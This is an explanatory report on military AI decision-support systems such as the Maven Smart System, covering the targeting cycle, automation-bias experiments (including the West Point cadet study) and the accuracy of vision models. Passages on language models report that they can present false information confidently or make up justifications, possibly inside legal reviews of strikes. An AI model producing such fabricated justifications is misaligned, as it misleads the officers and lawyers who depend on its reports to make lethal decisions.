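# Military overreliance on AI decision-support systems: the evidence, the arguments for cutting back, and the rules adopted

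## What are AI decision-support systems, and where do they enter a targeting decision?

An AI decision-support system (AI-DSS) is software that uses artificial intelligence to analyse information or recommend options to a person, who makes the decision. Armed forces use such software for supply, maintenance, conflict forecasting and wargames. Its most contested use is targeting, which means choosing which people, objects and places to attack, and with what weapons. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on an AI platform to identify priority targets in the war that began in February 2026. Journalists have described comparable systems in Gaza and Ukraine. The worry about overreliance is that the person who formally decides whether to strike may trust the software more than its accuracy warrants, and so add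 little to what it proposed.

### Support systems and autonomous weapons

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute divide the work of a support system into describing, predicting and recommending. A system describes when it flags relevant items in a mass of reports, predicts when it forecasts enemy troop movements, and recommends when it ranks courses of action or makes a target nomination (a proposal to add a person or object to the target list). Some systems do only one of these. Decision-support software predates the current wave of AI, and earlier "expert systems" did similar work using hand-written logical rules. The newer systems use machine learning and, lately, large language models (LLMs), the text-generating models behind chatbots.

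AI decision-support systems are distinct from autonomous weapon systems. The Pentagon counts a weapon as autonomous if, after someone switches it on, it can choose and attack targets with no more input from a person, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Such a weapon need not contain any AI, and some analysts include landmines in the category. Autonomous weapons operate at the moment of attack, whereas militaries can use decision-support systems at almost any point from the first intelligence report to the damage assessment afterwards.

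Autonomous weapons and support systems also differ in how their mistakes lead to harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks unless something stops it. If a support system makes the same mistake, Blanchard and Bruun point out, harm follows only when a person accepts the output as true and acts on it. That is a safeguard in principle, but in practice it depends heavily on whether the person can and does challenge the output.

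The same equipment can be a decision-support system or an autonomous weapon, depending on how a military chooses to run it. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to fire at a target the system has detected and selected, and an auto-fire mode, in which it fires by itself. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly run an entire mission alone, but its operators must approve each engagement, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

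People usually describe these arrangements by the human's place in a decision loop. A human in the loop must approve an action before it happens. A human on the loop watches and can stop it. When the human is out of the loop, the machine acts alone. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) matches these phrases to the semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and autonomous categories in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The semi-autonomous match is inexact, because such a weapon may attack any member of a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, without separate approval for each.

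The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop, though many people assume it does. Before the directive's 2023 revision, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, reported in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the phrase appeared nowhere in Pentagon policy. The directive covers only weapon systems, so it seems to exclude software that produces information for a person and fires nothing. In 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive, and Just Security argued that the new version should make clear where AI that plans and advises belongs.

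### The Maven Smart System

The best-documented AI-DSS is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir built for the US military to combine intelligence data and support targeting. The project grew out of a record-keeping problem. In the years after 2001, Drew Cukor, the Marine officer who later founded it, saw analysts list al-Qaeda targets in Excel and draw the links between people in PowerPoint. In 2011, according to Lawfare, Cukor helped bring Palantir's data platform to Afghanistan, where combining records from different sources showed that US forces had raided one location at least 20 times.

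Drones over Iraq and Afghanistan recorded more video than the available analysts could watch, and some of it was never reviewed. The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to have computer vision screen the footage first. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over as the main contractor. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* distinguishes Project Maven, the wider Pentagon programme, which includes the models that recognise objects in images, from the Maven Smart System, the software platform that displays the models' output along with much else. Press reports often confuse the two. From 2022 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency produced the vision models, while the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office handled the text functions and paid for the licences. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg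 ordered the whole platform moved to that office and made a program of record, which means it has a permanent line in the budget. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that every US combatant command was using the platform by then.

The system displays its information on a map. It drew on 179 data sources in 2024 at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. Sources relevant to a strike include drone video, several types of radar, intercepted signals and written documents, many in formats that earlier software could not combine. Vision models search the imagery for objects such as vehicles and put a yellow box around each candidate, and analysts confirm or correct the label. A user can then select a detected object and see which aircraft or other weapons are within reach. A recommendation algorithm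 proposes and ranks the options, and the user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel, order the attack and watch the result.

Its users value this mainly for the labour it saves. Cukor said in 2026 that analysts once spent about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. According to an assessment quoted by CSIS, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used a targeting cell of roughly 20 people in exercises in 2023 and 2024 and matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000. This comparison is between exercises and a war, and it does not include how many of the targets were wrong.

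### Through the targeting cycle

The targeting cycle runs from a commander's aims, through finding, vetting and approving targets, to the strike and the assessment of its results. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US doctrine manual on targeting, divides it into six phases, which overlap and repeat. The cycle covers both deliberate targeting, which deals with targets that planners know about in time to include in a plan, and dynamic targeting, which deals with those that turn up too late for the plan, usually within the current 24 hours of operations. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* warns against equating the two with fixed and mobile targets, because planners can schedule attacks on most things that move, and a building may need to be attacked immediately.

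In phase 1, the commander sets objectives, priorities, the criteria for urgent targets and the rules on who may approve what. Blanchard and Bruun judge that using AI to shape such higher aims is more an aspiration than a reality, although wargaming software may influence those aims indirectly.

Most of the analytical work falls in phase 2, target development. Analysts break an enemy capability into parts (an air-defence network into radars, missile sites, airfields and command posts) and ask which of them matter. When they identify a possible target they open an electronic folder on it, and as the folder fills, the entry moves from a list of nominations to a list of candidates. Then come two checks with similar names:

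- Vetting is a review with the help of the intelligence agencies, to confirm that the place or person is what the folder claims. It is optional. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reserve it for targets at high risk of mischaracterisation or with a possible civilian use as well as a military one, because vetting everything would overload the agencies.
- Validation asks whether the candidate meets the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. A board or similar body normally does this before the target joins the approved lists.

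Staff keep a separate no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals and schools.

In this phase, Maven's vision models detect objects, and its target-management tools pass on a selected object as a potential target. Other systems reportedly nominate individuals whose daily movements and contacts resemble those of people already under suspicion. People still have to confirm the label, decide whether a case needs vetting, and validate the target. Even when the software correctly labels an object "truck", the board must also know whose truck it is and what it is used for.

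Phase 3 matches weapons to targets. "Weaponeering" means working out the type and quantity of weapon needed for the desired effect. Computer models of blast and penetration were helping with this long before Maven, which adds a ranked list of available aircraft and munitions. One American start-up has advertised a chatbot for choosing bombs. Trained and certified staff normally estimate the likely civilian harm, and the manual rules out deciding on a strike that may kill civilians "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process".

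In phase 4, planners assign forces and the commander accepts, rejects or amends the prioritised target list, with a military lawyer available to advise. Software can assemble the data on available forces and lay out the options. Staff condense each target folder into a brief and normally give the commander a summary of the whole plan. Even without AI, the person with the most authority over a strike relies on summaries of other people's analysis.

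Phase 5 is execution, where dynamic targeting has its own six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Sensors and software detect something, pin down its position and follow it. People must positively identify it, check it against the law and the no-strike list, choose a weapon and give the order. Planned targets go through the same steps to confirm them, and if it becomes apparent that one is no longer a lawful objective, those in charge must cancel or suspend the attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same rigour in dynamic targeting as for planned targets, but accept that staff may know a target in less detail before the strike. People therefore have the least independent information for checking the software in dynamic targeting, where it saves the most time.

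In phase 6, analysts assess the damage, look for collateral harm and recommend whether to attack again. Image comparison can speed this up. Klare writes that the current system can review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes. A mistaken damage report can then lead to a mistaken target nomination unless somebody catches it.

### What the language model adds

Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic, onto classified networks, and Claude went on to power Maven's text functions. The Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over contract terms in early 2026, and the Pentagon has since turned to other suppliers. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* reports that the parts of Maven that fuse data and assess battle damage are older than any language model and that Claude looks like an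 add-on, though much press coverage treats Claude and Maven as one thing. Specialised vision models, not Claude, detect objects in imagery.

The language model mostly works with text. Users can upload documents and query them in ordinary language, or build assistants that draw on the command's own information. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the geospatial agency, told the journalist Katrina Manson that such models also help analysts interpret an adversary's intent, outline possible courses of action and find patterns over time in thousands of detections. An unnamed official at the agency told Manson that the models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision, but this claim concerns only speed and rests on that one source.

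Sources disagree on whether the model recommends targets. Defense One, relying on Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*, describes it as a sophisticated interface that coordinates the other modules and does not itself recommend targets. Klare writes that commanders can use the combined system to generate target lists by type and rank them by strategic importance. Both may be right, since another component could do the ranking. Outsiders cannot settle this from the published material. But the narrower description probably understates the model's influence. If an officer asks which missile batteries matter most and the model answers in prose, its selection of what to include has already narrowed the officer's options.

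The parts of these systems fail in different ways. A vision model can mistake a bus for a missile launcher. A database can hold an entry that was true ten years ago but no longer is. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns in its 2025 review of military decision support that a language model can present false information confidently or make up a justification for it. Fixing one of these problems often does nothing for another, so "the AI got it wrong" is rarely enough to explain a bad strike.

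### Long before the approval

Much of what decides the outcome happens in clerical-looking work before anyone approves the strike, though public argument tends to focus on the approval. US regional commands keep databases and folders of possible targets in peacetime and hand them to the operational staff when a war begins. An analyst who summarises forty reports decides which doubts to include, and a search that misses one document leaves the folder looking complete. If software now does the summarising and searching, its errors reach the approving officer as background to the decision, with nothing to mark them as a machine's output.

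Outdated records can do the same damage without any AI. US missiles hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. The building had once belonged to the military base next door, and a fence had separated the two since sometime between 2013 and 2016, but the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change, according to preliminary findings reported by Defense One. Whether AI contributed to the error is unsettled. The case shows how an outdated database entry can pass through later stages of review when the people at each stage assume someone before them has checked it.

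This is also why a rule that a human must approve every strike covers less than it seems to. It requires a human decision at one point, but it doesn't specify who or what assembles the facts, or ensure that the person approving the strike can check them.

### Use, trust and overreliance

Overreliance means trusting a system more than its accuracy at the task warrants, so heavy use alone does not establish overreliance. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran. They could have done this by relying carefully on a very accurate system or by hastily approving the outputs of a poor one. Determining which requires knowing how often the system's outputs were wrong and how often people accepted the wrong ones.

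Suppose a vision model labels vehicles correctly 95 times in 100 in open desert and 70 times in 100 in a crowded city, and an analyst accepts every label in both places. The analyst lets through 5 errors per hundred in the desert and 30 in the city. This is plainly overreliance in the city, but whether it is in the desert depends on how the labels are used. Five errors in a hundred may be tolerable if the labels only decide which images a second analyst examines, and intolerable if they lead straight to an attack. Calibrated reliance would mean trusting the system more or less depending on its accuracy in the conditions of use. It also means doubting the labels that are likely to be wrong, since an analyst who rejected 30 in every 100 city labels at random would match the error rate but still approve most of the mistakes.

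Conditions shift constantly in war. CSET warns that AI systems tend to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data, and that data about combat is scarce. It also traces some overreliance to organisations, which may make hasty or under-resourced decisions because a system seems easy to use. Individuals also tend to follow automated recommendations instead of checking them, which psychologists call automation bias. Trusting a system too little can also lead to deaths, for example if an officer dismisses a correct warning that civilians are present merely because software produced it.

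## Why do people over-trust a machine's recommendation, and how often do soldiers do it?

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong recommendation, as when an analyst accepts the label "missile launcher" on a bus. In an error of omission, a person misses something, such as a clinic, because the system did not flag it. Psychologists have produced both kinds in laboratory experiments since the 1990s, but no one knows how often serving targeting staff make them. The nearest evidence is an experiment on cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, who followed wrong advice about half as often as civilians of their age.

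### The original experiments

The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment in 1999. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes it in detail. Eighty students flew a simple simulated aircraft through eight trials of a little over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button when they passed certain points on a map, and pressed others when a gauge went into the red. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told this group that the aid could make mistakes or miss things, and that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

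Each student faced 100 events. In six of them, the aid gave no alert although the student needed to respond. Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of these events on average, while students without it missed 3 per cent. In another six events, the aid recommended something that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed these wrong recommendations 65 per cent of the time on average, and nearly a quarter of students followed all six.

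These students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82 per cent of the time when the true figure was 94 per cent. An inflated belief in the machine's accuracy therefore can't be the whole explanation. Students who made more errors were more likely to say that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map. They seem to have stopped looking at instruments they knew were better than the aid.

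Students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for students without it. But they did much worse on the few events where the aid failed. An armed force that judged a system only by its average performance would see the improvement and could easily miss the new kind of error.

Professional pilots behaved similarly. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit display gave a false warning of an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that they could check five other indicators of a fire. Almost all of them shut down the engine anyway, then said in a questionnaire that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. People's statements about how they would use a system can therefore be a poor guide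 to how they use it.

### Why people stop checking

Skitka's explanations, as Aviation Today summarises them, come mostly from ordinary social psychology. People prefer to save mental effort. They work less hard on a shared task than on one they do alone, and they appear to treat a computer as a partner in the task. They also tend to regard computers as authorities. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield*, add "moral buffering": a soldier who defers to a machine may feel less guilt if the outcome is terrible. Almost all of these explanations can apply to people who don't believe the machine is always right.

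A very accurate system makes over-trust worse in one respect, because its users seldom find an error when they check it. An analyst who checks a system that is wrong one time in five will find an error in every five checks, on average. If the system is wrong one time in 200, the analyst may go for days without finding one, and will reasonably start to feel that checking is a waste of time. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

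A more accurate system can be safer even if its reviewers catch fewer of its errors. Suppose a system is wrong 10 times in 100 and its reviewers catch half the errors, so five get through. If a better system is wrong once in 100 and its reviewers catch nothing, only one gets through. But that error has a reviewer's approval, which people later in the process may take as independent confirmation.

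People monitor automation less well when manual tasks compete for their attention, according to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey. The problem affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not overcome it. Time pressure seems to have a similar effect. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites evidence from medicine that automation bias is strongest in ambiguous or rare cases, under time pressure, and with software that encourages users to accept its output by default.

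The evidence on workload is mixed. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* tested software that warns clinicians about prescribing errors. Participants made both kinds of error, but contrary to what the researchers expected, neither more complex tasks nor interruptions changed the number of errors. The result may not apply to an officer who has minutes to approve a strike, because being interrupted is different from having too little time to check.

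Language models may add to the problem, since they write fluently whether or not they are right. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which physicians using a modern language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes another experiment, in which clinicians worked through difficult eye cases with and without a chatbot. They felt more confident and less burdened with the chatbot, even in cases where they had changed a correct answer to an incorrect one. Explanations from the software do not necessarily help. Kahn and colleagues warn that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. They draw on *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies of automation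 bias in work with modern AI.

### A little knowledge of AI

Most of this research used small samples of students, pilots or clinicians. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested a military task on about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or enemy by the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds, five easier and five harder.

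After each answer in the real rounds, participants usually received advice and could change their answer. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described it either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still in testing and training, and they made its advice right or wrong at random. These combinations give eight conditions. In the ninth, participants received no advice and their first answer stood.

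People with the least background in AI changed their answer after the algorithm's advice 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On their account, complete novices are wary of AI, people who know a little are too impressed by it, and people who know a lot have learned its limits. Wariness can lead to algorithm aversion, which means rejecting an algorithm's advice even when it is right or more reliable than the alternative.

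The curve suggests bias but does not measure it directly. It counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so it measures how much people relied on the AI without showing whether that was too much. Another result does bear on calibration. Among participants who had done badly in practice, the share of changes that corrected a mistake rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as AI background increased.

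The survey also measured "background" loosely. Four-fifths of the index came from questions about experience and familiarity, such as whether people had programmed, used certain applications or read about AI in the news. The rest came from a two-question quiz on AI, which only 25 participants got fully right. The survey compared different people at a single moment, so it can't show that learning a little about AI makes someone more biased.

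Participants' confidence in their own ability also mattered. Those who got every practice round right changed their answer after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right.

### The West Point experiment

Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to West Point cadets in May 2025. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a very small grade bonus. The researchers compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

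The researchers measured errors only in the easier rounds with AI advice, because in the harder rounds one of the three features was completely hidden, so nobody could check the answer by eye.

| | Matched civilians | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Rejected correct advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
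| Adjusted rate of following wrong advice | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The two rates for following wrong advice differ mostly because they have different denominators. The raw rate divides the errors by all the easier rounds with AI advice. This lowers the rate, because the total includes rounds in which the advice was right and nobody could make this error. The adjusted rate comes from a statistical model that covers only the 870 rounds in which the AI was wrong and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and trust in AI.

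Simple arithmetic gives nearly the same result. If half of the advice was wrong, the civilians made 143 errors in about 796 rounds with wrong advice, or 18 per cent, and the cadets made 20 in about 258, or 8 per cent. Most of the civilians' rise from 9.0 to 18.2 per cent therefore comes from counting only those rounds, rather than from the adjustment. The adjusted figure is also closer to what a commander would want to know, which is how often people follow the system when it is wrong. For the cadets it is fairly imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.4 to 12.1 per cent.

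The finding that both groups rejected correct advice about 45 per cent of the time is weaker than it looks. The 702 civilians each did five easier rounds and received AI advice in about 45 per cent of them, or roughly 1,580 rounds. The analysis covers almost exactly that number, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. A participant who was already right and kept the answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. Otherwise, if half the advice was correct, civilians rejected correct advice nine times out of ten, which is hard to believe. Kahn and colleagues caution that their measure cannot separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's first answer.

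The same problem probably makes the rates for following wrong advice too low, since people whose first answer was already wrong didn't need to switch to follow it. But it doesn't explain the cadets' advantage. If they were right more often to begin with, as their practice scores suggest, they had more correct answers that wrong advice could lead them to change.

Another result supports the view that the cadets' trust was better calibrated than the civilians'. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when the adviser was supposedly well tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was still in testing. The civilians barely distinguished between the two (11.7 and 11.4 per cent). However, neither group responded significantly differently to AI and human advice, so the experiment may mostly have measured how willing people are to take advice from anyone, rather than how much they trust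 machines.

### How far the West Point result goes

The respondents were cadets, not serving targeting officers, and they took the survey in a median of 12 minutes, with no lives at stake, no superior waiting for an answer and no long shift behind them. The advice they received was wrong about half the time, and they got no feedback on it during the real rounds. They therefore could not become complacent through months of working with a system that is nearly always right, which is the situation that should worry a targeting cell most.

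The cadets also took part three years later than the civilians, in 2025, after chatbots had come into general use. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little, because the aircraft task doesn't depend on technical knowledge and the average person still knows little about AI. They accept that the later date explains some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI. AI background did not predict errors in their model, which counts somewhat against the date as an explanation. But because all the civilians answered in 2022 and all the cadets in 2025, no statistical adjustment can fully separate the effect of West Point from the effect of the year.

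The cadets were better at the task from the start. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, against 52 per cent for the civilians, which is hardly better than chance. Someone who is close to guessing has good reason to take advice from an algorithm that has supposedly been tested extensively, so it seems harsh to call this bias. The gap between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, which supports their interpretation, although five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

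The experiment also did not measure errors of omission. Participants could change an answer only after receiving advice, so the researchers could not observe what people miss when a system gives no alert. This is a large gap, because a system's failure to flag a school or clinic is one of the mistakes that a person reviewing a strike most needs to catch. Skitka's students missed 41 per cent of unflagged events, but on a very different task.

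The study's useful but narrow finding is that cadets at one academy resisted wrong advice better than young, educated civilians did, on a visual task where participants could check the answer themselves. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's teaching about AI may be the reason but say they cannot prove it. The academy also selects its students, and those who volunteered may differ from those who did not.

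### What officers say and what they do

Another military experiment found no automation bias. Dobos and colleagues showed short video clips to 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy and asked them to decide whether to shoot a person approaching friendly troops. Some clips had labels, styled like the output of object-recognition software, that identified what was on the screen correctly or incorrectly. The labels made no detectable difference to their decisions. The researchers suggest that the trainees trusted their own eyes. The study could have missed a modest effect with only 81 people, and the researchers warn against assuming that AI will have no effect on a real battlefield.

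The Australian result fits reasonably well with the West Point one. In both experiments, people could see the evidence for themselves, and the military participants mostly resisted bad advice. A targeting officer often can't see the evidence. If the software has summarised forty reports or matched a phone to a suspect, the officer has nothing to look at that would show whether the output is right, and rejecting it means finding the time to redo the work.

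The evidence on serving officers comes mainly from surveys of their attitudes. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. He used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents judge descriptions with varying features so that the researcher can estimate how much each feature matters. Officers trusted AI for strategic decisions more when it had a non-lethal purpose, was more precise, and was subject to international oversight and some human control. Lushenko takes this as evidence against the claim that service members defer uncritically to machines, and cites a 2025 study by Miron and colleagues in which senior British officers weighed largely similar factors.

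*Trust but verify*, an earlier article on battlefield AI (Lushenko, 2024), reported that service members doubted the merits of working with AI in a hypothetical war against a near-equal opponent. The survey varied nine features of the technology, according to the Modern War Institute's version of the article.

These surveys show that officers have considered views about AI, which is evidence against the idea that soldiers are naive enthusiasts. But the surveys measure trust, not errors, and people with sensible views can still make mistakes. The pilots who shut down the engine also held sensible views about fire warnings. An earlier article, *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies...* (Lushenko, 2023), adds that officers may do this even when they distrust the technology. An officer who doubts a system may still use it because the unit has adopted it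 and there is no other way to keep up, so officers who report low trust in a survey may still rely heavily on AI at work.

### Overreliance without a biased individual

An organisation can rely on a system too much even if everyone in it thinks clearly. Kahn and colleagues give the example of standard procedures that require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The resulting mistakes would come from senior leaders' decisions, not from the operator's automation bias.

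It is sometimes right to require people to defer to a machine. In its flight manual, the Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to stay "out of the loop" and monitor the launch when they take off by catapult from an aircraft carrier, because the flight computer sets the aircraft's angle and a manual correction makes a crash more likely. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, uses this case to argue that having a person oversee a machine does not in itself make it safer. The rule is sound because the computer is better than the pilot at this task, in conditions that the Navy knows well.

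The vision model from the earlier example was right 95 times in 100 in the desert and 70 in the city. Suppose a headquarters tests it only in the desert and tells analysts to pass on every high-scoring label after a 30-second check. The unit then moves to the city. An analyst who follows the procedure exactly will pass on many wrong labels, even if the analyst doubts the system. The procedure is at fault, because it is based on the model's accuracy in the desert and leaves analysts too little time to notice that the model is less accurate in the city.

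Procedures can lead people to over-rely on a system even if no rule tells them to trust it. A commander may set a daily number of targets that leaves no time for checking. The software may require one click to accept a recommendation but a written justification to reject it. A headquarters may cut the staff who used to gather the facts by hand, and so lose the only people who could have noticed that the system was wrong. According to Horowitz and Kahn, an organisational habit of defaulting to automated settings contributed to the fatal Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003.

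Adding another reviewer may help less than an organisation expects. In a second experiment, Skitka compared students who worked alone with students in crews of two, where both members had to monitor the instruments. The crews made no fewer errors of either kind. The second student also had multiplication problems to do, to simulate a co-pilot's other duties, and most people who review targets have other duties as well. Three officers who sign off on a target after reading the same machine-written summary may provide only one independent check, or none, even if their headquarters counts three.

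An experiment on individuals would not detect this kind of overreliance. The analyst in the desert-and-city example could score perfectly on the aircraft task and still keep passing on wrong labels. Kahn and colleagues suggest studying the problem through laboratory experiments with whole teams. An armed force could also use its own records to compare how often its staff reject the system's recommendations with how often those recommendations later prove wrong.

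## How reliable are these systems, and how many errors can a human reviewer catch?

We could answer much of this question if we knew how often a system's target nominations are wrong and what share of the wrong ones its reviewers reject, but no armed force appears to have published either figure. The best-known figures for the Maven Smart System put its accuracy at about 60 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. But they date from 2024 and measure object recognition in images, which is only one step towards choosing a target. Simple arithmetic can still show how much depends on the reviewers and which errors even careful ones will miss.

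### How the systems fail

A vision model can mislabel an object or miss it. The first models that Project Maven sent to Somalia, in 2017, did both. They assessed each frame of video separately, so a label flickered on and off as the model recognised an object in one frame and missed it in the next. Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book on the project, told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the models also flagged nearly everything. The special operators disconnected the software. When they tried it again, a model spotted a person hiding in bushes whom human screeners had missed, but more than half of its detections were wrong, according to Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*. A system that is mostly wrong can evidently still be useful, provided that an analyst can dismiss bad labels quickly and nobody acts on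 a label alone.

Models can also mislabel people, and an analyst can't catch those mistakes by looking at a picture. *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (Viveros Álvarez, 2024) describes a hypothetical system that searches photographs, intercepted calls and social media contacts for an enemy commander's collaborators. It could wrongly label someone a collaborator just because they went to the same school as the commander.

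AI systems can become much less accurate when conditions differ from those in their training data, a weakness engineers call brittleness. Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an example in December 2021. An experimental program first received data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle. When it then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*.

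That figure is one general's spoken estimate. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Radar Sweep* (2021) and Livingstone's *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), which Air Force Times also carried, both credit the story to Defense One. Livingstone describes the 25 per cent as accuracy "in real conditions", but the original account mentions only a test with a different sensor, angle and number of missiles.

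Simpson was more worried by the program's confidence score, which stood at 90 per cent. A score is well calibrated if labels that score 90 per cent are right about 90 per cent of the time. An analyst who trusted this program's scores would expect 10 mistakes in 100 labels and would get about 75. Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. The damage is worse if a headquarters sends only low-scoring labels to a second analyst, because nobody then rechecks the high-scoring mistakes.

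Better training data is hard to get. Armed forces hold huge amounts of overhead imagery but few pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles from other angles, so developers increasingly train models on artificial images derived from real ones. Conditions also keep changing in war. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson said that Maven's models were not adapted to Ukraine, to snow or to tanks when Russia invaded in February 2022. The Americans collected more satellite images, including of the column of tanks heading for Kyiv, and had contractors retrain the models overnight. They then began to find targets. Smaller changes can also matter. In later work on drone boats, sea spray on a lens sometimes made a model lose track of a ship.

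The enemy also tries to make conditions unlike the training data. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian company that makes semi-autonomous drones, told Livingstone that automatic targeting captures less than half of its targets because the rest are camouflaged. This is one manufacturer's estimate for drones at the front, not a measurement of a decision-support system, but it is a reason not to rely on test-range results.

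Better vision models won't necessarily expose a wrong record. If a database still lists a block of flats as a barracks, the building may look much the same from above. The Los Angeles Times has reported on the ageing target databases that the Defense Intelligence Agency oversees, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Wrong labels can also get into the training data, and the model then learns to repeat them.

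Language models sometimes produce fluent but false text, which could affect the legal review as well. According to Livingstone, the Claude model inside Maven also drafts legal justifications for strikes. If so, a lawyer may receive a well-written argument that depends on a fact the model made up.

### Where the Maven figures come from

Livingstone, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, reports that Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time overall and less than 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility, while human analysts managed 84 per cent. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* adds that the figures come from tests and that the analysts worked with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. The figures probably originated in a magazine article that Manson published after visiting that corps for an unclassified demonstration,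 so they likely describe models from around 2023.

These accounts leave out most of what a tester would want to know, such as which objects the test included, how many images there were, and whether the people and the software saw the same ones. It is also unclear what "60 per cent" measures. It could be precision, the share of a system's labels that are right, or recall, the share of the real objects that it finds. Suppose 100 missile launchers appear in a set of images. A system that marks 60 of them and nothing else has perfect precision but only 60 per cent recall, because it misses 40 launchers. If it also labels 40 buses as launchers, its recall stays the same, but its precision falls to 60 per cent and analysts have 40 false labels to reject.

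Analysts who are right 84 per cent of the time get 16 objects in 100 wrong, so having one of them check the software won't remove every mistake. If both took the same test and their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be wrong on about 6 objects in 100 (0.40 × 0.16). But people and software probably struggle with many of the same images, such as those with snow, haze or camouflage. If the software was also wrong on every object that the analysts got wrong, both would be wrong on 16 in 100.

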